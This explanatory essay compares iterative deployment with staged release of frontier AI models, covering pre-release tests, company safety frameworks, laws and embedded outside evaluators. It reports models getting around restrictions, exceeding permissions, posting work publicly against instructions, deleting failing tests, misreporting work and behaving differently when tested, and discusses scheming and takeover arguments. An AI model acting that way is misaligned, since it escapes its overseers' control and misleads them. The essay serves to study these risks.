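# Trial and error versus staged deployment of powerful AI systems: how models are checked before release and where the checks fall short

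## How a frontier model reaches its users, and two ways of checking it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It answers questions, writes software and, increasingly, carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build such models. Before releasing a new model to the public, a company has its staff and some outside experts test it. These tests miss some faults, so the company also monitors the model in use, corrects the faults that turn up and applies the lessons to the next model. OpenAI calls this practice iterative deployment. Many safety researchers want a stricter approach, staged release with gates. The company would widen access to each model in steps, and at each decision point, or gate, it would need stated evidence that the next step is safe.

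The two practices have much in common, and their differences are easier to see when we follow a model from training to public release.

### From training to published weights

Developers train a frontier model rather than write its behaviour line by line. They build a large network of simple computing units, feed it examples, and let an algorithm adjust the strengths of the connections, called weights, when the network makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main phases of training. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. In post-training, developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the others, alternating this with tests until the model does what they specified. Only the developer sees faults at this point. Undoing a mistake takes time and money,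 but the developer can return to a saved version or train again.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026, gives an unusually full account of how Anthropic checked the model. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's staff could start using earlier models as soon as a version looked ready on the tests run during training. Because Mythos Preview was so capable, the company first restricted it to a small testing group for 24 hours, while specialists ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, meaning settled aims of the model's own that conflict with its developer's, and staff began using an early version on 24 February. The most concerning behaviour surfaced after that, during monitored internal use.

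Internal deployment, meaning use by the developer's own staff and systems, exposes faults to employees and to any automatic monitoring the company runs, but outsiders see almost nothing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about external releases. A company can reverse internal deployment by switching the model off. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), for example, OpenAI paused staff access to a model that had behaved in ways the company's tests had not caught, wrote new tests based on those failures, strengthened the safeguards and then restored limited access.

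On 7 April Anthropic announced that it was giving Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners, organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. Partners use a model on tasks and systems that the developer's staff do not have, so they can find faults that staff would not. How many of these faults the developer learns about depends on what partners report and how far it may monitor their use, though it can still end any partner's access.

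Anthropic decided not to open Mythos Preview to everyone. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reports that when the company first showed the model, it made wider access depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards. On 9 June, it opened general access with a new model in two configurations (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Fable 5, which has new guardrails, is for the public, and Claude Mythos 5 is for vetted users. Anthropic kept this split for the next version, according to *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026).

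General access lets more people notice a fault, but each of them sees only their own conversations. The company can look across all conversations because it hosts the model, keeping the weights on computers it controls and giving customers access through a website or a programming interface. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, lists what a host can still do after release: monitor usage, cap the number of requests, spot odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. One withdrawal came in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic's most capable models off the market, according to The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*.

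Some developers go further and publish the weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. Elon Musk's xAI did this in August 2025 with Grok 2.5, which Musk called its best model of 2024, as Jiang reported in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*. More people can then look for faults, and they can search more thoroughly because they can inspect the weights. But the developer can no longer see how people use the downloaded copies, and it loses every control on the host's list over them.

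*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company with a closed model can still publish its weights later, but that publishing them is irreversible. A company that hosts its model can correct it for all users at once, while a developer that has published the weights can only offer a correction and hope that others adopt it. Users can also strip out the safeguards, though with the largest models this takes a lot of computing power and skill. The framework's admission that publication is irreversible is more telling because three of its contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes weights itself.

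### What carries over from ordinary software

AI companies took their release practices from the software industry. Engineers run regression tests, which are stored checks with known right answers, on every new version to make sure a change has not broken something that used to work. In an A/B test, they give two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compare a measure such as how many people finish a purchase. They may also send a new version a small share of the traffic, say one request in a hundred, and raise the share while error rates stay normal. If the rates jump, they roll back to the old version. This works well for an online shop because faults show up quickly, engineers can count them, and the old version still works as well as it did before.

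The fit is poorer for AI models. A regression test needs a right answer. A program that calculates sales tax has one for every input because the law specifies it, but a request to improve a difficult letter has many good answers, and no specification lists them. Developers also cannot list every use of a model. Under risk-management guidance, organisations should state a system's purpose and foreseeable misuses, but Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature for frontier models, whose abilities vary with the wording of a request and the tools connected to them.

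Chance also affects test results, because a model normally picks each next piece of text by a weighted random draw. The same question can get a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. If a model fails on a certain request one time in fifty, ten runs will all succeed about 82 per cent of the time (0.98 to the tenth power), and an engineer who stops there will mark the test as passed.

A model is also harder to repair than conventional software. A programmer can change a faulty line of code and trace which other parts depend on it. A model has no such line, so the developer has to train it further or put a filter around it, and further training can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning, extra training on a chosen set of examples, weakened models' safety training even though the examples were harmless and commonly used.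 Developers therefore need to repeat the old tests after every correction, and probably add some new ones.

A/B tests and small-traffic releases also have weaknesses. Comparing user ratings favours answers that people like, which can include flattery and confident mistakes. A release to one per cent of traffic will reveal common faults but may well miss rare ones, and on a service with several hundred million users it still exposes millions of people to the new model.

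Rolling back to an old model doesn't undo what the new one has already done. Before the pause OpenAI described, its model had posted work to a public website, although its instructions allowed only an internal channel. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other people had already seen the method and used it.

### Iterative deployment and staged release

In iterative deployment, a developer releases one model, learns from its real use and corrects faults before releasing a more capable one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* links the practice to an expectation that AI will improve gradually, so that people can learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

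Staged release means making one model available to a growing group of users. The term's meaning has shifted since 2019, when OpenAI used it for publishing its GPT-2 model in successively larger versions, and it has no settled definition for hosted models. One expert interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) used it broadly to cover the whole sequence from research papers to hosted access to the release of the weights.

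The two approaches can look the same from outside. An iterative deployer may also widen access in steps. OpenAI, for example, allows for limiting a risky model to trusted users or constrained settings. It presented the model it paused and restored as a success for iterative deployment, but an advocate of staged release could claim the episode just as fairly. Iterative deployers also have gates. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's internal rules for the most serious risks, the company does not deploy a model whose capabilities reach a level labelled "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach.

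The two approaches lead to different decisions when testing is inconclusive. Testers may, for example, be unable to establish whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. If the burden of proof lies on those who would hold the model back, the company releases it and watches for harm. If the burden lies on those who want to release it, the company waits until someone produces evidence that it is safe. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers could not rule out such help from their new models and released them with additional safeguards, which falls somewhere between the two approaches.

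Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, criticised the company's post on safety and alignment for favouring release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, which he thought put the burden of proof in the wrong place (Fortune, 2025). The post contains no such rule. OpenAI writes there that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for its criteria. Brundage's criticism seems stronger for models below the framework's thresholds, where release is the default.

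Staged release can also be weaker than it sounds. If access widens on fixed dates regardless of what the company finds, the release is slower but doesn't depend on those findings. When release does depend on a condition, someone still has to decide whether it has been met. Anthropic made wider access to its Mythos-class models depend on sufficient safeguards, and Anthropic itself decided when they were sufficient. The company adds in the system card that its own safety policy had not required it to hold Mythos Preview back, so it chose to impose this condition. Many people in government, industry and research want developers to explain their reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Ziosi and colleagues report that a few developers have begun to write safety cases for particular risks, but the methods are still new.

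### Three kinds of fault

A method that works well for finding one kind of fault may be useless for another. Ordinary quality faults include invented facts, code that does not run and bad advice. These affect users directly and give them reason to complain, so wide use reveals many of them, at least where users can tell a good answer from a bad one.

In misuse, the model does what it is asked, and the harm comes from the user, who may want help with fraud or a cyberattack. That user won't complain and will try to look harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Testers look for these weaknesses by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, and hosts search their usage records for misuse.

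A model may take unwanted actions even when its user means no harm. An AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, may exceed its permissions to finish the task or misreport what it did. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview found rare attempts to get around restrictions, most often when missing access or a technical failure blocked the model's task. A user who sees only the finished work may never learn of such behaviour, and testers may also miss it if the model recognises a test and behaves differently.

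These categories overlap, so classifications differ. A model that deletes failing software tests instead of repairing the code has done poor work, but it has also done something nobody authorised. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups unreliability and loss of control together as malfunctions, while OpenAI counts a model's actions on a user's behalf as misalignment if they have unintended bad consequences. Both also list effects on society, such as lost jobs, which come from the wide use of many models and are hard to detect by checking a single one.

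Narrow access helps more against some of these problems than others. Limiting a model to vetted partners immediately shuts out most people who would misuse it, and Anthropic judged that the limited release of Mythos Preview significantly reduced that risk. It does much less to prevent unwanted actions by the model, which can begin on the first day of internal use, when staff connect the model to the developer's own systems. It also makes quality faults harder to find, because a small group of users makes fewer complaints.

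## The checks made before release, and what laws and company rules require

Most of what outsiders know about how a company checks a model before release comes from the company's own documents. OpenAI's documents on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, are a good example because the model triggered the company's strictest rules. *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, announced that the model had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and one the company had never assigned before. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later.

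### The checks on GPT-6 Astra

Capability tests come first, because their results determine how much protection a model needs. Testers give the model tools and a hard task, such as breaking into a copy of a well-defended computer system, and see how far it gets. They often test a version the company has trained not to refuse, since refusals would hide the ability they want to measure.

OpenAI defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out attacks that use them, without step-by-step human guidance, once it has suitable tools and access. OpenAI had earlier judged that Astra might be able to do this, and after further tests it concluded that Astra could. The definition leaves a lot to judgement, because someone has to decide how many systems count as "many", and how well protected they must be, before any test result can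 settle the matter.

Reaching the level did not stop the release. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before deployment at the High level, and during development as well at the Critical level. A capability test therefore determines which safeguards are required, but doesn't block a release by itself. Underestimating a model's capabilities is worse than overestimating them, because the company may release the model without safeguards it needs, rather than just spend money on ones it doesn't.

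OpenAI red-teamed Astra with difficult requests from real users and from people trying to make the model misbehave. OpenAI reports that Astra handled these requests more safely than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refused fewer harmless requests. The second result matters because a model could avoid giving harmful answers by refusing everything. Astra also behaved more safely when it was working as an agent and a user asked for help with fraud or planning a violent attack.

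These comparisons with an older model are evidence that Astra is better, but not that its remaining failures are rare enough. Each failure could also do more damage because Astra can do more. The April 2025 framework has no red-teaming failure rate above which OpenAI must hold a model back. Requests from past use are also limited as test material because people made them to weaker models. Someone who wants to attack a hospital's network may ask Astra for things that weren't worth asking its predecessors.

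Safeguard tests cover the filters, monitors and access limits around the model. Testers try to get forbidden help out of the complete system and record how often they succeed, how much effort it takes and how many legitimate requests the safeguards block by mistake. Once OpenAI had accepted that Astra could carry out serious cyberattacks, the case for releasing it depended heavily on this check. If testers had found an easy and reliable way past the safeguards, OpenAI would have had a reason to hold the model back until it had fixed the weakness.

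Anthropic's releases depend even more visibly on safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the latest versions of the public Fable and the restricted Mythos, which are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. In the system card for the previous version, Anthropic explains that these safeguards block certain tasks in fields where the same knowledge can serve attack or defence. Someone who found a general way around them would therefore have much of what Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations.

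Before restoring staff access to the long-running model it had paused earlier in 2026, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards switched on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. This is encouraging, but because OpenAI built the safeguards in response to those same incidents, the test is better evidence about faults it already knew of than about new ones. The company also notes that the model does not necessarily repeat its earlier actions in a replay.

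Alignment tests check whether a model behaves harmfully when no user has asked it to. One type is the honeypot, a situation that testers set up to tempt the model into breaking a rule, often by making it seem that nobody is watching. A model may pass because it has learned a general rule, or because its training included something very similar. It therefore matters which tests the developer wrote after training, since the model cannot have been trained on those exact tests.

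OpenAI added this information to the Astra card on 9 September, six days after publishing the card. In that revision, it clarified which alignment tests it had built after training, and how its honeypot test related to the training and to an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It warned that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and said readers should weigh the results alongside the remaining failures, the signs of evaluation awareness (the model recognising that it is being tested) and the limits of monitoring. It also covered "verbalized metagaming", its term for a model using its chain of thought (the working it writes out before it answers) to reason about how it will be graded or rewarded.

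The April 2025 framework sets thresholds for what a model can do but none for how misaligned it can be, so it is harder to say what alignment result would have stopped the release. Evidence of good alignment can support an argument that the safeguards are sufficient, but the company decides how much weight to give that evidence.

OpenAI employees report on the model's capabilities and safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, which makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, then decides whether to release the model and accepts the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The framework doesn't let anyone outside the company veto a release, although the US government has intervened in some releases.

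### What each method can reveal

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published three months after Astra's release, divides the company's methods into fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing.

A fixed test puts every model through the same situations, so a company can compare one version with the next. But the results may not carry over to real use, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI's discussion of fixed tests covers both problems, which it calls external validity and evaluation awareness. The company had already concluded in July that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

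OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long tasks. A ten-minute test would miss this, as well as what a model does after its tenth failed attempt to get past an obstacle. To address this, the company makes its tests resemble real use in the mix and length of tasks, and builds new tests from past failures. It reports that models that improved on the new tests also behaved more safely in use. But a developer can build a test from a failure only after it happens, so the test comes too late to catch the first model that fails in a new way.

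Monitoring covers training and staff use, where the model does real work that nobody designed as a test. OpenAI groups these with deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model answers real past conversations. Monitoring can catch behaviour that no one thought to test for, provided the monitor identifies it as bad. But staff use the model differently from typical users, mostly to write code and do research, and few of them will try to commit fraud. Finding no problems inside the company is therefore better evidence about the model's own unwanted actions than about misuse.

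In adversarial auditing, a person or another model searches for bad behaviour and changes tactics along the way. Getting the model to lie about its work proves that it can happen, but an auditor who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong places or run out of time. The share of attempts that succeed also doesn't measure how often the fault occurs in ordinary use, because the auditor chose situations where it seemed likely.

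It is hard to set a strict requirement for releasing a model. A company can easily set a pass mark for a fixed test, but fixed tests are poor at finding unknown faults. Audits are better suited to finding them, but it is hard to specify in advance which audit results would allow a release.

OpenAI spreads its checks over a model's life. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes containing models in sealed-off computing environments during research, testing alignment and watching behaviour closely during internal deployment, and guarding against both misuse and misalignment once outsiders have access. Testing alignment at the internal stage makes sense because misalignment can do damage as soon as staff connect a model to the company's systems. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

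### Who sets the thresholds, and when they give way

Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have frameworks of their own. The versions compared here date from 2025 and early 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3, February 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3, September 2025 |
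| Main dangers covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the model, automated AI research | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
| Needed for release of a dangerous model | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | A public assessment of the risk and of the company's measures against it | A safety case that the company's reviewers accept |
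| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from an internal panel | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Internal governance councils |

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview mainly because of its cybersecurity capabilities, for which the company's policy had no formal threshold. This helps explain why the policy did not require the restriction. Another company in the same position could have released the model without breaking its own rules.

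All three companies also take competitors into account. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must first acknowledge the change publicly and judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. Google has said that whether it adopts its own measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. Anthropic used to promise not to pass a threshold without the matching safeguards, although from October 2024 its policy allowed it to lower them if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Version 3 of the policy dropped that promise. The company now says it will delay development if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

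There is a reasonable argument for such exceptions. If criminals can already use a rival's model for an attack, withholding an equally capable one protects few people and may give the less careful company more influence. But each company judges for itself whether a rival has been careless. If companies relax a threshold in response to competition, they will also relax it when the pressure to release is strongest, which is when it would be most useful. OpenAI's conditions reduce this danger somewhat, because a public announcement would at least let others challenge the company's reasoning.

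Companies can also rewrite the rules. On 19 August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was doing so after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity tests. The company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, while it strengthened its safeguards. Less than two weeks later it assessed Astra against the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold, so it was making its most demanding release decision to date while revising the rules for such decisions. Revising rules after an incident is sensible, but anyone checking whether a company kept its word has to check which version applied at the time.

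*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues, scored the frameworks of twelve companies. Its 65 criteria were based on risk management in safety-critical industries and covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern that process. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best existing practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52 per cent, 17 percentage points above the highest actual score.

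The study found that nearly every framework lacked three things: a numerical limit on the risk the company would tolerate, a statement of the capabilities at which it would pause development, and a systematic way to look for risks it had not yet thought of. The missing limit matters most for release decisions. A panel cannot determine from a phrase such as "sufficiently reduce the risk" whether one chance in a thousand of a major attack is acceptable, and two careful people could disagree about the same test results. Companies can fairly reply that nobody knows how to calculate such a probability for a frontier model, whereas aviation and nuclear regulators have decades of accident records to draw on when they set numerical targets.

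The scores predate Anthropic's version 3. They also apply only to documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. But outsiders can only hold a company to what it has published, so vague wording is a real fault.

### Safety cases for release

A system card reports test results, and a safety case adds the reasoning that connects those results to a decision. The writer starts with a claim about a particular use, for example that public access to a model with certain filters will not substantially help criminals attack hospitals. The writer then breaks this claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each and states the assumptions. Critics can challenge any step, and everyone can see which test result would invalidate the argument.

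*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several ways a developer could argue that a model is safe. The simplest argument is inability, meaning that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if someone wanted it to. A developer can also argue that its control measures would prevent the harm, or that the model is trustworthy enough not to cause it. Inability is the easiest to support with capability tests, but developers can no longer argue it once models become capable enough. OpenAI could not use it for Astra in cybersecurity after concluding that the model was Critical, so it had to rely on safeguards and alignment, for which evidence is harder to gather and interpret.

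Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examines the danger that a model will try to subvert the measures its developer uses to align and control it in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). In an argument about this danger, a developer should be able to claim that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests and red-teaming found no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it during internal deployment, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Only the claim about tests and red-teaming rests mainly on what people usually mean by checks before release. To assess the others, an assessor would have to examine the training process, the records of staff use and the monitoring system, which are usually open only to the developer.

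OpenAI supports safety cases with reservations. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which deals with training rather than release, the company calls them an aspiration. It doubts that AI developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. An aircraft maker that changes a wing can reuse much of its last safety argument, but an AI developer whose new model can suddenly work unsupervised for days may have to write a new one.

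A safety case can also become a formality, since the people who write it usually want the answer to be yes. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the hazards that destroyed it. A safety case therefore needs an independent reader with the time and expertise to disagree. Google DeepMind's framework requires a review of the safety case before the company releases a model that has crossed a threshold, but the reviewers work for the company.

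### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

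No California official approves the release, and the law does not require a company to use outside evaluators. It mainly turns a company's promises into legal duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The company can change those promises if it publishes the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature had passed a stronger bill that barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents.

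The European Union has the most demanding rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. The code is voluntary; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta declined. Signatories must define in advance what level of risk they consider acceptable and may put a model on the market only if they judge that its risks are within that level. They must also send a report on the model to the European Commission's AI Office. Independent outside evaluators must take part in the testing, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

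To meet these obligations, OpenAI has written a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI says it overlaps with the company's Preparedness Framework but may define catastrophic risk differently. California's definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident, whereas the April 2025 Preparedness Framework concerns thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new framework also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which had its own threshold in the 2025 framework. In these respects, the laws have widened what OpenAI has to examine.

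The Preparedness Framework is also broader in that it applies to models regardless of how much computing was used to train them. A threshold based on computing is easy to check, but if developers learn to train an equally dangerous model with fewer operations, that model may fall outside a law meant to cover it.

### What outside testers can see

Outside testers could partly make up for this reliance on the company's own judgement, but only if they have enough time and access. Until recently, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), they often received the final version of a model shortly before its public release. Testers can still report faults at that point, but the company has already trained the model, used it internally and planned the launch.

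Apollo Research adds that some of the worst risks may arise during internal deployment, when a misaligned model could, for example, tamper with the training of its successor. Testing the finished model comes too late to prevent this, and Apollo says it could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testers can't learn this by questioning the model. Evaluation awareness is another reason for deeper access, since testers who see only a model's answers have little chance of telling whether it would behave the same way outside a test.

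Apollo proposes embedding evaluators in the company with the same access as employees. It has an interest in this, because it wants to do the work itself and also offers a monitoring product, but its point about timing is still valid.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangements include conversations with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a process for settling disputes.

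Staff from Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, under terms published in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They will study how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also see selected internal tests, many records from past training and testing, and safety case documents. This is far more access than outsiders usually get, though Transluce says it is not comparable to an employee's.

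OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment and keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results on models that remain internal, so the public will not learn from its report about any serious problems the evaluators find in those models. It can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, so readers should know where the evidence is incomplete.

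The published terms don't give Transluce a say in whether OpenAI releases a model. Its complete findings will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can review release decisions. Transluce can also raise concerns about access or redactions directly with the committee.

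## When learning from failure is safe: the arguments

No set of checks finds every fault before release, so every developer learns something from real use. How much developers can safely rely on this depends on how AI develops and whether lessons from one model still hold for a much more capable one.

### The case for learning by release

OpenAI gave its reasons for iterative deployment in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which it published in early 2025. The argument has three premises:

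1. AI improves in small steps. The first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any mental task about as well as a person, will be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.
2. Developers can't foresee every problem from theory. By watching each system in real use, they learn how to make the next one safe.
3. Society needs time to adapt, and it gets that time if people meet slightly better systems one after another.

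OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, developers could have practiced for it only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019.

The first premise doesn't guarantee the second. A bridge may carry slightly heavier lorries every year without visible damage until one breaks it, and an engineer who had only watched the earlier crossings would have little idea which lorry it would be. Small steps make it likely that the next model will resemble the last one, but a developer also needs reason to think that its dangers will be similar too. OpenAI partly concedes this, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems.

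The third premise is about the public, so it would support releasing a model even if the developer expected to learn nothing from the release. But small steps in quick succession may leave people little time to adapt. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes two schools of thought. One holds that AI will spread like earlier technologies and ordinary policy can keep up, while the other holds that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will develop and spread at a speed humanity has never seen. OpenAI adds that developers should not release a superintelligence until they can reliably align and control it, which means they could not rely on learning how to do so by releasing it.

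### When small steps have large effects

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepts OpenAI's conclusion for the models of early 2025 but argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that it will stop being true. He expects phase changes, in which precautions that worked for one model stop working or no longer match the threat from the next. He also thinks safety methods will probably fail at about the same time as failures become much more dangerous, because greater capability causes both.

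Steady progress can produce a sudden change in what a model can do. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a model must complete each one on its first try. If it succeeds at each step 60 per cent of the time, the whole attack works about once in 165 attempts (0.6 to the tenth power). At 80 per cent per step it works about once in nine, and at 95 per cent it works more often than not. A developer counting only successful attacks would see almost none and then a great many, even though the model improved gradually at each step. The example is simplified, since a real attacker can retry a failed step, but it supports Mowshowitz's warning that a developer who responds only to harm it can already observe will respond too late. He thinks iterative deployment works well only if developers use it partly to find out when to stop.

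He also finds it strange to go ahead with a deployment despite serious uncertainty about whether it is safe, especially if nobody can undo it. He would therefore let a company that hosts its model be more aggressive than one that publishes the weights. But shutting down a hosted model doesn't reverse every effect of its release. Mowshowitz argues that ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a rush of interest in AI and spending on it, and OpenAI could hardly have reversed that by switching ChatGPT off a month later.

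Because any one safeguard may fail, OpenAI stacks several, so that all of them must fail before anything goes wrong. How much this helps depends on whether their failures are related. If four safeguards each miss one attack in ten, one attack in 10,000 gets past all four when their failures are independent, but one in ten does when they all miss the same attacks. Mowshowitz fears that the safeguards would mostly fail together when the attacker is a highly capable model, because the skills that get it past one would mostly get it past the others. He would count four such layers as at most one extra chance to stop the model, though he expects them to work better against ordinary misuse and strange accidents.

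*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) also examines whether alignment techniques fail independently or share their failures. Because failures may be shared, a company deciding whether to release a model shouldn't multiply the failure rates of safeguards it tested separately. It has to attack the whole system at once, which OpenAI says it does in addition to testing the components.

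### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection goes further. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, he argues that an AI above some level of capability could kill everyone if its aims were wrong. He calls the first run of such a system the "first critical try". If alignment failed on that try, nobody would be left to learn from the failure. He doesn't think alignment is impossible in principle, and he expects that researchers would solve it with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

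The argument applies to any failure that permanently ends people's ability to correct the system, for example because the system controls the computers they would need to shut it down. People who find extinction far-fetched can therefore still take it seriously.

Yudkowsky accepts that researchers can learn a lot from weaker systems, but he gives several reasons why that may not be enough. Some problems appear only once a model is capable enough to have them. For instance, a model can't deliberately look better behaved than it is until it understands what its developers are looking for. If this kind of deception appears about halfway through the list of alignment problems, he reasons, half of the problems will first appear after it. He more or less says that one half is a guess, but whatever the fraction, developers would be looking for all the later problems in a model that might be hiding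 them.

Researchers can try to create a future problem early, in a laboratory, and practise solving it. Yudkowsky grants that this helps if they foresee the right problems, reproduce them realistically and find solutions that still work when the real problems arise, but he doubts they will manage all three.

He also expects several safeguards to break at once after a rapid gain in capability, but his evidence for this is thinner. His example is human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants for a very long time, but then they developed technology quickly and invented contraception. This is a single case, and natural selection differs in many ways from training a neural network. The example shows that such a break can happen, but gives little idea of how likely one is.

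Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they call the two periods Before and After. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the book's online supplement, gives the hypothetical example of testing whether a colleague called Bob would make a good dictator by first making him mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so he has never had a real chance to seize power. His good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

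A developer could try to trick a model into believing that it has such a chance. But a model that falls for the trick is less capable than one that sees through it, so the developer would be testing the wrong model. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that to predict the more capable model's behavior from the weaker one's, researchers need a theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable, and nobody has tested one.

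Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he rejects the further claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures, and he accuses Yudkowsky of often conflating the two. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* allows for some learning, so the remaining disagreement is about how much of it will carry over to the critical try.

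### Raising the stakes gradually

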